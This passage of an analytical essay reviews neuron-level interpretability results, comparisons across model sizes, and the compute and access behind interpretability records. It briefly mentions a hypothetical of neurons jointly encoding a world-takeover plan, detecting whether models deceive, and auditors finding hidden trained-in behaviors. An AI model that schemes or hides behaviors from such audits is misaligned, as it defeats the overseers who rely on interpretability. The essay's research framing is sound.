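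Unlike the 2023 count, the 2026 figures measure whether the things that activate a neuron belong together. A neuron can pass this test even if no one has shown that a description predicts its activity. GPT-2 XL did not change between the two counts, so the rise from 1.7 to 70 percent must come from better tools, a different criterion, or both. Sampling error matters little, since the margin of error for 500 neurons is about four percentage points. Measuring how much the tools improved would require scoring the new descriptions by the 2023 method.

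The Qwen figure also counts a different unit, the pole of a neuron. Because u · x in the formula above can be positive or negative, a neuron in such a model can add its output vector or subtract it. Cammarata calls these two directions the neuron's poles. A neuron that responds to legal language at one pole and to cooking at the other contributes two successes to a count of poles, but could be a failure in a count of neurons.

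About 7 percent of the poles had two related functions, and Cammarata's team did not yet understand 2 to 4 percent. Cammarata explains in a footnote that these shares depend on what counts as one thing and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. For instance, when a neuron for Donald Trump is weakly active, the text may be about MAGA hats or people connected to him. Looking only at strong activations, he found in small samples that about 97 percent were not arbitrary mixtures. He included a rough overall number partly because early readers felt lost without one, and he advises against taking it as precise.

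Some apparent mixtures come from the tools. A neuron for the Titanic seemed to have unrelated functions until the researchers noticed that it was often active just before the word "boat". Their tool had analyzed only the preceding text. Another neuron was active on "pr" and on strings of encoded web addresses. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found that they contained "pr" words.

In *I Can See Everything*, the blogger thezvi considers the essay an important advance but also rejects a direct comparison between 1.7 and 90 percent. He thinks most people have concluded that more neurons have one central concept than they had thought. Cammarata goes further, claiming that neurons have one central concept more or less everywhere.

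Cammarata's summary says only that the results were similar in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, and refers readers to a companion paper for details.

### Sparse activity and short descriptions

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues published the companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on November 10, 2026. Its main results are for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token, so they do not directly test the claim about models with trillions of parameters.

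Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons matter at any one time. On each pass through the model, they removed the weakest 92.2 percent of the neuron activations in the experts. The model's loss rose by 2.9 percent, and they describe the effect on its capabilities as modest. Removing weak activations makes interpretation easier, because a neuron's meaning tends to be least clear when it activates weakly.

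They then traced which earlier neurons caused each of a neuron's activations and which later neurons used its output, and grouped activations with similar connections into modes, each representing a computational role. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. One neuron, for Colorado, also has a rare second mode for "tornado". The two words share an ending, so it is debatable whether the neuron has two roles or one role with an offshoot. Modes let a researcher describe both behaviors without settling that question.

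Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which Tigges and colleagues tested in three ways:

| Test of a description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell passages that activate the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Simulate the neuron's strong activations token by token | Recovers 73% of the damage from removing it, relative to a ceiling |
| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anywhere in 10 billion tokens of text |

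The comparison with random text is fairly easy to pass. A description such as "France" would pass even if the neuron responded only to French wine, because random passages seldom mention either. Simulation is more demanding because the description has to predict when the neuron is active and how strongly. The 73 percent is a share of the recoverable damage, which can be less than the total damage. For example, with invented numbers, if removing a neuron does 10 units of damage and at most 8 can be recovered, a score of 73 percent means recovering 5.8 units, or 58 percent of the total. The test also covers only strong activations.

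None of the three figures shows that neurons are better units than other directions in the same space. The natural control is to apply the same analysis to random directions, and the paper includes such baselines in its study of circuits. This control matters because Heap and colleagues found that SAE features from random networks often scored about as well as features from trained ones.

Tigges and colleagues write that some neurons are "genuinely polysemantic" and that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions. This claim is more moderate than the essay's title suggests, because it allows a neuron to have more than one meaning.

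### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of this evidence concerns the inputs that activate a neuron. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) instead examines what each neuron adds to the residual stream, using the J-lens to read the neurons' output vectors. Shone and Dunlap did the work in Anthropic's Fellows program and published it on November 23.

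One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was active on two unrelated prompts, one about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it promoted "John" in the output, but an automated description based on the neuron's inputs did not mention the name. A neuron can therefore look polysemantic from its inputs even when it always has the same effect on the output.

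A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled. A neuron could still add one concept in one context and an unrelated one in another, so this does not mean that 99 percent of neurons have one meaning. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Knowledge of a fact may therefore be spread across many neurons and still be interpretable.

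*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* tested whether neurons are useful in practice. Neurons chosen for their inputs and outputs generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, which is an advantage because the neurons need no extra training. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in models that had received extra training. These results partly meet Casper's 2024 demand that SAEs compete with existing methods on a practical task.

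Neuronpedia announced pages for 8.6 million neurons in nine models in *The Residual Stream* on November 9, 2026, the day before the companion paper appeared.

### From single neurons to a behavior

Neel Nanda called Cammarata's work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look polysemantic.

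Cammarata already answers part of this criticism in his essay. He thinks where one draws the line matters little for interpretability, and why things share a neuron matters more. He regards a neuron with two or three related meanings as one neuron with a few grouped meanings. This is reasonable for studying the network, but it weakens the 90 percent figure. If related meanings count as one, the result depends on how hard the researcher looks for a relation, and a capable AI agent can probably find one between almost any two things. The simulation test is a better safeguard than agreement on a definition, because a strained description would predict the neuron's activity badly.

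Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had a perfect description. He told Hindustan Times that it will be hard to guarantee a complete picture from what individual neurons do. In his deliberately silly example, a neuron for pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks, and neither neuron's description would reveal this. GPT-2 XL alone has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and a behavior can depend on hundreds of neurons at once.

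In the GPT-2 small circuit, knowing that the Name Mover Heads copy names does not explain why the model chooses "Mary" over "John", because other heads direct them to the right name. Similarly, a catalog of neurons only lists parts, and explaining a behavior also requires describing how those parts interact.

Cammarata responds that understanding accumulates. In passages that thezvi quotes, he compares a network to a jigsaw puzzle or crossword, in which each solved piece limits what the neighboring ones can be. He thinks it may be easier to understand a whole network than to look for one vague concept such as deception, which may consist of many smaller parts. He concludes that this might be most of what interpretability needs, but calls that last step highly speculative.

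The work on circuits gives this answer some support. Arora and colleagues used individual neurons to build and test explanations of simple behaviors, and Tigges and colleagues use connections between neurons to define what each one does. But these circuits are in models with 8 to 35 billion parameters, while the claim about Kimi K3 concerns individual neurons. The record is now in the trillions of parameters if describing components is enough. It is 405 billion, for the Llama model that Prakash and colleagues studied, if researchers must also show by intervention how the components or their activations produce a behavior.

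## Are larger models harder to understand? Comparisons across model sizes

If progress is measured by model size, explaining a behavior in Llama 3.1 405B counts as more progress than explaining one in GPT-2 small. This makes sense if larger models are harder to understand, as researchers usually assume. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) gives three reasons to think so. Larger models have more interacting components, they may store more features in superposition, and the effect of any one attention head on the output may be more diffuse. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) adds that large models have abilities that smaller versions lack, so techniques developed on small models may not carry over.

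A larger model may be harder to understand because it has more components, because its components are less clear, or because its behavior is more complex. A model can be harder in one of these ways and easier in another. For example, a network whose neurons each have one obvious meaning takes longer to read than a network with half as many confusing neurons, but each step is easier.

Researchers can measure the number and clarity of components by applying the same method to models of several sizes, but measuring the complexity of behavior requires a different kind of experiment.

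### Clarity in image models

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested whether the units in larger image models are easier to understand. A unit is a neuron or, in some networks, a group of neurons that detect the same pattern at every position in the image. There was reason to expect an improvement, because a larger model has more units and so less need for superposition, and because models trained on more images make decisions more like people's.

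"Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models" compared nine models, from GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about 1 million images and others on 400 million. For 84 randomly chosen units in each model, crowd workers saw nine images that strongly activated the unit and nine that activated it least. They then had to pick which of two new images activated the unit more. Guessing is right 50 percent of the time.

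People chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model when the examples were photographs, and most of the differences between models were not statistically significant. The models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60 to 85 percent, but the more accurate models were no clearer. Scores were lower overall when the examples were synthetic images designed to excite the unit, and they tended to be lower for more accurate models. Training on more data may have changed which layers of a model were clearest, since later layers were clearer than early ones in the two models trained on 400 million images.

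The 80 percent figure comes from the easiest version of the task, in which the two new images were those that activated the unit most and least in the whole collection. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two models with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of activation. Scores dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples they fell almost to chance. People had learned what activates a unit most, but they understood its general behavior much less well.

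A later experiment casts doubt on the comparison between models. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's activation range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit detects. People should then have done no better than guessing, but they scored 60.0 percent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 percent for ViT-B/32, probably because they could still rule out the image that resembled the weakly activating examples.

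ResNet-50 originally scored 83 percent and ViT-B/32 scored 80, which made ResNet-50 look clearer. But measured from each model's own baseline, ViT-B/32 gained about 27 points, compared with 23 for ResNet-50. Colin and colleagues ran this control on only two of the nine models, so nobody knows whether corrected scores for all nine would still show no effect of size.

In their own study, Colin and colleagues avoided the problem by removing the choice between two images. They used features from sparse autoencoders instead of single units, and asked people to click where a feature would be active in a new image or to describe it in words. On the clicking test, where 50 is chance, an ordinary image classifier of size ViT-B scored 86. Four newer and more versatile models of the same size scored between 71 and 79.7, and a smaller classifier, ViT-S, scored 80.3. Training therefore mattered more than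 size in this comparison. Across the six models, clarity did not correlate with performance on any benchmark. People's confidence was also a poor guide to clarity, since they were most confident about the features of DINOv2, which scored lowest on the clicking test.

Automated measures give somewhat different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that, among convolutional networks (an older design for image models), the smaller and less accurate ones usually score lower on interpretability. Vision transformers, the design that Colin and colleagues studied, also usually score lower. Together, these studies don't show that clarity gets steadily worse or better with size. They also cover a very small part of the range of model sizes that matters for the yardstick, because the largest model that Zimmermann and colleagues tested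 has fewer parameters than GPT-2 small.

### Concepts and neurons in language models

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied seven language models over a wider range of sizes, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. All seven belong to the Pythia family, whose developers trained every size on the same data. For each of more than 100 concepts, such as "this text is in French" or "this is Python code", Gurnee and colleagues measured how many neurons it takes to detect the concept.

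Their tool was a sparse probe, a simple classifier that may use at most k neurons from one layer. If a_i is the activity of neuron i and S is the chosen set of neurons, the probe reports the concept when

Σ_{i∈S} w_i a_i + b > 0, with |S| ≤ k.

Gurnee and colleagues trained probes with k from 256 down to 1 and scored them on new text by the F1 measure, which combines precision P (the share of detections that are correct) with recall R (the share of real cases detected):

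F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose a neuron is active on 90 of 100 French passages and on 30 passages in other languages. Its recall is 0.90, its precision is 90/120, or 0.75, and its F1 is 0.82. If one neuron scores about as well as 256 neurons together, the model represents the concept sparsely, and a researcher can study that neuron instead of a large group.

On average, representations became sparser as models grew, but the trend depended on the concept. Larger models were more likely to have a dedicated neuron for a programming language or a fact about a person. The sparsity of representations changed little for parts of speech and two-word compounds such as "social security". The smallest models had the sparsest representations of some of the simplest properties of text.

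Gurnee and colleagues think two processes explain this pattern. Larger models learn rarer concepts, some of which get their own neuron, but they also split broad concepts into narrower ones. A small model may have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large one has separate neurons for abbreviations, Python constants and words capitalized for emphasis online. A probe for capital letters then needs several neurons, so the concept looks less sparse even though each neuron is more specific. Cammarata's image models fit this account, since the smaller ones had broader neurons than the larger ones.

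A fixed list of concepts can therefore make large models look less clear than they are, and it can also make a single neuron look clearer than it is. One neuron detected the titles of research papers with an F1 above 0.95, but in ordinary text fewer than half of its activations were on such titles. The rest were on section headings, which were too rare in the test set to affect the score. The study is good evidence that large models have neurons for many concepts people can name, but it doesn't show what share of a large model's neurons are clear, because the researchers looked for neurons that matched their concepts instead of sampling neurons at random.

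Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that were active almost only on French text and tested the effect of setting them to zero. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 neurons, zeroing one such neuron raised the average loss on French text by 8 percent. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000 neurons, it raised the loss by 0.2 percent. The neuron in the larger model is just as easy to label, but knowing what it responds to explains much less of how the model handles French.

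How easy a model is to understand also depends on design choices other than size. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's 2023 project in which GPT-4 described the neurons of GPT-2, reports that training models with a different activation function (the nonlinear step inside each neuron) improved the descriptions' scores. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) adds a module for human-readable concepts to the model. All four of its measures of interpretability improved as training compute grew over a thousandfold range. This shows that scaling up a model need not make it harder to understand, but it is weak evidence about ordinary models, because these models were built to be interpretable and the measures were designed for them.

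### The same algorithm with more parts

Larger models have more components, and OpenAI found in the GPT-4 family that they also need larger dictionaries for an equally good reconstruction. But for someone explaining one behavior, only the number of components that take part in it matters.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Curt Tigges and three co-authors measured this in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks:

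- indirect object identification, the task from the GPT-2 small circuit;
- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name;
- completing a range of years with a later year;
- making a verb agree with its subject.

To find each circuit, they estimated the importance of every connection with a method that needs the same number of runs regardless of model size. They then searched for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80 percent of the model's performance.

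For indirect objects, the researchers also tested whether the models follow the same algorithm. For each step of the GPT-2 small mechanism, they compared the effect of disabling the expected heads with the effect of disabling everything that could have supplied the same information. If the first lowers the logit difference by 2.1 and the second by 3, to take invented numbers, the expected heads account for 70 percent of the step. In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the heads for the last step, which choose the name to output, scored above 70 percent and the others generally scored above 50 percent. (The smallest model never learned the task.)

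The match was not exact. The 160-million-parameter model did not use the heads that detect duplicate tokens. Heads that lower the logit of a repeated name made GPT-2 small slightly worse at the task, but they helped the Pythia models because they lowered the logit of the wrong name.

Individual heads also gained and lost functions during training. One head in the 160-million-parameter model began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, but the algorithm stayed the same because other heads did the copying. A description of the algorithm therefore stays accurate for longer than a list of heads does, and it applies better to other models.

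Larger models tended to have more heads and MLPs in their circuits. The correlation between model size and circuit size was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for indirect objects and for verb agreement, and 0.9 for years. These correlations don't measure how steeply circuit size rose. A circuit that grew from 20 components to 30 could produce the same correlation as one that grew from 20 to 800. Each correlation also covers only a handful of model sizes.

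For this kind of task, checking the larger model takes more work but reveals little that is new. Measured by model size, finding the indirect-object algorithm again in a 2.8-billion-parameter model would count as more progress than discovering it in GPT-2 small. Tigges and his co-authors warn that the results may differ for harder tasks, which allow more varied solutions. They studied only the Pythia family, so they also could not tell how much the results depend on the design those models share.

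### Attention design against parameter count

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, compared two families and concluded that the design of a model's attention matters more than its size. In the standard design, which Pythia uses, every attention head computes its own queries, keys and values. The Qwen2.5 models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. With h heads and n shared sets in a layer, the groups have r = h/n heads each, and head i computes

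softmax(Q_i K_gᵀ / √d) V_g, where g = ⌊i/r⌋

and d is the length of a head's vectors. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has 28 heads and 4 shared sets, so groups of seven heads read the same keys and values.

Venkatesh disabled heads one at a time, starting with the most important, and counted how many it took to eliminate 80 percent of a model's performance. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, continuing a repeated string of random tokens, as induction heads do, and recalling facts such as the capital of France. For fact recall, Venkatesh tested each model once on all the facts it could recall and once on only the facts that every model in its family could recall.

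| Task | Pythia 160M | Pythia 1.4B | Pythia 6.9B | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Repeated tokens | cannot do the task | 22 | 28 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Facts the model knows | 135 | 36 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Facts the whole family knows | 135 | 50 | 93 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The differences between families are larger and more regular than those between sizes. Within Pythia, the count rises with size on one task and falls steeply on another, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that larger models always spread a behavior over more components. The most important heads also changed with the difficulty of the facts in Pythia, but not in Qwen2.5.

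Venkatesh also reports a sudden change within Qwen2.5. The most important head for facts is in layer 4 in the smallest model, but in layer 0, the first layer, in the two larger ones. Disabling all attention in layer 0 cut accuracy on facts by 36 percent in the smallest model, 97 percent in the middle one and 93 percent in the largest. Venkatesh describes this as a collapse to a single bottleneck between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The change of layer is clear, but the paper is inconsistent about how many heads must be removed in the smallest model, with eight in the text and one in the results table. If the table is right, the number of heads didn't fall, and only their location changed.

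A bigger problem with comparing the two families is that some of the apparent concentration comes from how heads are counted. Groups of heads in a Qwen2.5 model share keys and values, and Venkatesh's method disables a whole group at once and counts it as one head. A single removal disables half of a layer's attention heads in the two smaller Qwen2.5 models, but only one in 32 in Pythia-6.9B. This affects the paper's list of the five most important heads for indirect objects, where all five belong to one group in each Qwen2.5 model. On repeated tokens, six removals in Qwen2.5-7B could disable as many as 42 heads, more than the 28 removed in Pythia-6.9B.

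Removing a component can also break a behavior that the component doesn't explain. If half the attention in the first layer stops working, every later layer receives unusual input. As a control, Venkatesh disabled random heads in the middle layers, which did no damage. This shows that some removals are harmless, but it doesn't show that the first-layer group is specific to names or facts. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the first layer was the bottleneck for both names and facts, as one would expect if it did general preparatory work.

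Another weakness of the indirect-object results is that the Pythia models only slightly preferred the right name. Their logit difference was 0.29 to 0.55, or odds of less than 2 to 1, whereas GPT-2 small's odds were about 35 to 1 on the prompts that Wang and colleagues used. A small disturbance is enough to destroy 80 percent of such a weak preference. Venkatesh also ranked the heads using only 20 sentences.

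Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families also differ in their training data, tokenizers and training methods. The prompts for the facts were sentences to complete for Pythia but questions to answer for Qwen2.5. Isolating the effect of the attention design would require training matched models with and without shared keys and values.

Nobody appears to have replicated the comparison directly. The closest independent check is *Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, which examines how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. Qwen models of different sizes had very similar circuits, in which a few localized heads supply the relevant signal. Other families had qualitatively different circuits. This supports the claim that a model's family matters more than its size, at least within this range, but it doesn't show that attention design is the reason.

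### Behaviors that only large models have

None of these comparisons tests whether the more complex behavior of large models is harder to explain. Researchers can only compare sizes on a task that the smallest model can do, which excludes every behavior that only large models have. The Pythia results show that a simple algorithm can recur across a range of sizes, but they aren't evidence about how a model plans a long argument or what determines whether it deceives someone.

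*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* predicts that such behaviors will be harder to understand because they involve many circuits at once, and how circuits combine and interfere is harder to work out than any single circuit. This prediction is plausible but not based on measurement.

The studies that set size records provide limited evidence on whether larger models are harder to understand, because much smaller models can also answer simple multiple-choice questions and track characters' beliefs. The Chinchilla and Llama 3.1 405B studies show that researchers can analyze a simple behavior in a very large network, which mainly tests whether they can handle more components.

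The attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku cover behavior such as planning a rhyme, but on many prompts they gave little insight. The complexity of a commercial model may not be the reason, since graphs of much smaller open models often failed too. A better test would have researchers explain an easy task and a hard one in the same large model, then compare how long each explanation has to be to predict the model's answers equally well.

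## What else the record tracks: compute, access and publicity

The size of the largest model with an explained behavior can grow because researchers have learned to explain more, but also because developers train bigger models, let their own staff study them or spend more on the work. The table lists the dates, access and computing power for the main milestones.

| Model | Released | Analyzed | Delay in months | Analysts worked for the developer | Disclosed parameters | Training compute / largest known at the time of analysis |
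|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Feb 2019 | Nov 2022 | 45 | No | 0.1 billion | — / — |
| Chinchilla | Mar 2022 (announced, never released) | Jul 2023 | 16 | Yes | 70 billion | — / 2.1 × 10²⁵ (GPT-4) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Mar 2024 | May 2024 | 2 | Yes | — | — / 5.0 × 10²⁵ (Gemini 1.0 Ultra) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Oct 2024 | Mar 2025 | 5 | Yes | — | — / 4.6 × 10²⁶ (Grok-3) |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2025 | 3 | No | 671 billion | — / 4.6 × 10²⁶ (Grok-3) |
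| Llama 3.1 405B | Jul 2024 | May 2025 | 10 | No | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ / 4.6 × 10²⁶ (Grok-3), or 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | Before release; paper in May 2026 | 0; 3 for the paper | Yes | — | — / about 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |

The last column counts arithmetic operations and uses estimates by Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI models. A dash marks a missing figure.

### Shorter delays

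The delay between a model's release and its study fell from almost four years for GPT-2 small to zero for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic's researchers examined before its release. The delay fell partly because a developer's staff can start before release, while outsiders have to wait for the weights. But outsiders also got faster. They took 45 months to study GPT-2 small, 10 months for Llama 3.1 405B and 3 months for DeepSeek R1.

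GPT-2 small exaggerates this trend. Wang and colleagues wanted a model small enough to analyze in detail, so the model's age is poor evidence of how quickly they could have studied a new one. The R1 study was also much shallower than the Llama study, which probably helped it appear sooner.

A delay matters because the largest models keep growing. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a delay of d months lets the frontier grow by a factor of

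5^(d/12),

which is 1.3 for Claude 3 Sonnet's two months, 2 for Claude 3.5 Haiku's five and 8.5 for Chinchilla's sixteen.

Llama 3.1 405B fell behind the largest model faster than the formula implies. When Meta released it in July 2024, it had used 76 percent as much compute as Gemini 1.0 Ultra, the largest model on Epoch AI's list at the time. Ten months later, when Prakash and colleagues published their study of how Llama tracks beliefs, it had used only 8 percent as much as the largest model. The formula implies that the largest model's compute would grow by a factor of 3.8 over that period, but it grew by a factor of about 9 because xAI released Grok-3. Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch estimated to have used more than 10²⁶ operations, and Epoch projects around 30 such models by the start of 2027.

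### How far the record holders were from the frontier

Some of the gaps in the table can be narrowed with rough arithmetic. For a dense model, training takes about six operations per parameter per token. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch's data, applies this rule to Llama 3.1 405B, which learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the same rule gives about 5.9 × 10²³ operations. That is about 3 percent of the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released four months before the interpretability study of Chinchilla appeared.

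For the Claude models, the estimate for a larger model in the same family gives an upper limit on training compute. Epoch estimates that Claude 3 Opus took 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. If Claude 3 Sonnet took fewer, it used under a third of Gemini 1.0 Ultra's compute. Epoch's estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. If Claude 3.5 Haiku took fewer, it used under 8 percent of Grok-3's compute.

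These limits are loose. Anthropic publishes too little to calculate compute directly, and Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* cites Claude 3 as an example of this problem. Epoch instead estimated compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fitted a curve relating score to compute, using models whose compute it knew, and then took the median of the resulting estimates for the model in question. In tests on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was more than four times too high.

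Even with errors of this size, none of the record holders up to mid-2025 is likely to have been the largest model of its time. Claude Opus 4.6 may have come closer, but its training compute has no estimate. The compute of the largest model is also uncertain, because Epoch can only report the largest *known* training run. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is barely above Grok-3, although the long-run trend is fivefold growth a year. Developers may have trained much larger models without publishing enough for an estimate.

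### What scaling cost Anthropic

Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability* (June 2024) described some of the work behind the Claude 3 Sonnet study, published the month before. The post was meant to recruit engineers, so Anthropic had a reason to emphasize the difficulty, but its two examples are concrete.

The first is shuffling, which the researchers do because a sparse autoencoder may otherwise learn patterns that come only from the original order of the activations it trains on. At the start of the project, the data fit on a single chip. By the 2023 paper on a one-layer transformer, the data had grown to 100 billion points of about a kilobyte each, or 100 terabytes.

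The researchers first split the shuffle into jobs that each produced one part of the shuffled data. But every job had to read the whole dataset to find its part, which took hours and later days. They then switched to a method that works in passes. Each job reads a different slice of the data, shuffles it and distributes it across, say, 100 files. The first files from all the jobs together make up a random hundredth of the dataset, which then only has to be shuffled itself. If one machine can hold 100 gigabytes, two passes are enough for 10 terabytes and three for a petabyte, so the 100-terabyte dataset takes three.

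The second example is finding the passages that researchers read to work out what a feature means. For each of millions of features, they wanted the tokens in a 100-million-token dataset on which it was most active, plus a random sample of weaker cases. This was too much for one job, so they split both the tokens and the features among many jobs and merged the results. They also wanted each feature's activity on the surrounding tokens. Because each feature's examples are scattered across the dataset, they added a pass that collects the activations for each group of features into a separate file.

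None of this is interpretability research in a narrow sense. Anthropic says shuffling a large dataset is not a novel problem, and it adapted its solution from a blog post. But it expected engineering to be one of the major bottlenecks for the field. Its interpretability team had 18 members and was looking for at least five senior engineers and two managers. A small university group would have struggled to repeat the project even with Claude's weights.

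Much of this computation also has to be repeated for new models. Axios' *Researchers shed light on AI's "black box"* (2024) pointed out that each language model may need its own catalog of features. Google DeepMind's first Gemma Scope release used more than a fifth as much compute as training GPT-3, and the Gemma 3 models later needed new dictionaries.

### New methods and larger budgets

Chinchilla has about 600 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, and the record moved from one to the other mostly through existing methods. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether those methods still worked on a large model. They added the analysis that compressed queries and keys to three dimensions, but they reached the larger size because they had access to Chinchilla and spent months studying it.

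Anthropic similarly describes the step to Claude 3 Sonnet as applying the same technique to a model several orders of magnitude larger. The largest dictionary had roughly 8,000 times as many features as the main one in the 2023 paper. About two-thirds of those features were dead, so much of the larger compute budget was wasted. OpenAI later changed the training method and left far fewer features dead, a technical advance that the attempt to scale had made necessary.

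Claude 3.5 Haiku is the opposite case. Its transcoder had 30 million features, slightly fewer than the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet, and the model was probably smaller. The compute budget may not have shrunk, because a feature that writes to many layers needs more parameters than one in an ordinary autoencoder. Still, the gain in understanding came mainly from replacing the MLPs and tracing the links between features, which the 2024 method could not do.

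In the Llama study, Prakash and colleagues did not have the budget to run one of their tests on the 405-billion-parameter model, so they set the record with weaker evidence than they had for the 70-billion-parameter model.

In these cases, the largest increases in size mostly used methods already developed on smaller models. The largest gain in explanation, the attribution graphs, came from applying a new method to a model that was probably no bigger than the previous one. This judgment is based on a handful of projects. To measure how much the methods themselves contributed, researchers would have to apply old and new methods to the same model with the same budget, and nobody has done this across the whole record.

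Using an old method on a much larger model can still be a valuable experiment. Critics had argued that results from toy models would not transfer, and more work on toy models could not have answered them. Lee noted in 2024 that much earlier research had used models such as GPT-2 that were too small for practical use, while people were using Claude 3 Sonnet in real applications. Anthropic's researchers also did not know at first whether sparse autoencoders would work at all, and they paid for larger experiments only as the smaller ones succeeded. If the method had failed on Claude 3 Sonnet, that would have been important news for the field.

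### Who can set a record and who can check it

Researchers need access to a model's internal activations to patch them or train a sparse autoencoder on them. Anthropic sells access to Claude's text output but not to its activations. With a closed model like this, only the developer, or someone it invites, can set a record or repeat the experiment.

Because GPT-2 small's weights are public, Miller and colleagues could rerun the test behind the 87 percent faithfulness figure. They found that the result depends heavily on how one removes the other components. Nobody outside Google DeepMind can do the same for the 45 components in Chinchilla. Outsiders also cannot check the 0.72 correlation between calculated and measured influences in Anthropic's attribution graphs, or look for prompts on which the explanations fail.

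Researchers outside Anthropic have repeated several of its methods on open models, including circuit tracing on Gemma and the J-lens on Qwen. These replications are good evidence that the methods work elsewhere, but they can't confirm a finding about Claude, since a different model may solve the same task differently.

The record for outside researchers depends on which model weights developers publish. *Compute-intensive models* ranks models released up to February 2025 by estimated training compute. Of the top 16, only Llama 3.1 405B, Mistral Large 2 and Nemotron-4 340B had downloadable weights. Each larger open release immediately raises the limit on the size of model outsiders can study. Meta's release of Llama 3.1 405B made a 405-billion-parameter record possible for anyone with enough hardware, and DeepSeek's release of R1 did the same for 671 billion. Goodfire then used the trillion-parameter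 Kimi K3 to extend its claims about neurons to that size. An increase in the outsiders' record can therefore start with a release decision that involved no interpretability researchers.

In November 2026, OpenAI began an arrangement between closed and open access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed to give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to some of its internal resources. Depending on the assessment, these include model checkpoints (versions of a model saved during training), source code and training data. Goodfire's researchers will work at OpenAI and analyze models while they are in training. Goodfire could therefore explain a behavior in one of OpenAI's largest models before the public has heard of it.

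Other outsiders still could not repeat the work. Goodfire plans to publish some findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi quotes the terms for Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. The terms are reasonable for a company with trade secrets, but a reader may have to accept a result without seeing the evidence. thezvi welcomes the agreements and the choice of assessors, but he thinks they fall short of the access, comparable to an employee's, that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

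### Golden Gate Claude and the 2024 announcement

Anthropic announced the Claude 3 Sonnet study as "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model", and Axios repeated the wording. Google DeepMind had published a detailed look inside Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, ten months earlier. Chinchilla was never a product, so the claim is defensible, but only because of the term "production-grade". A reader could easily take it to mean that nobody had studied a large model before.

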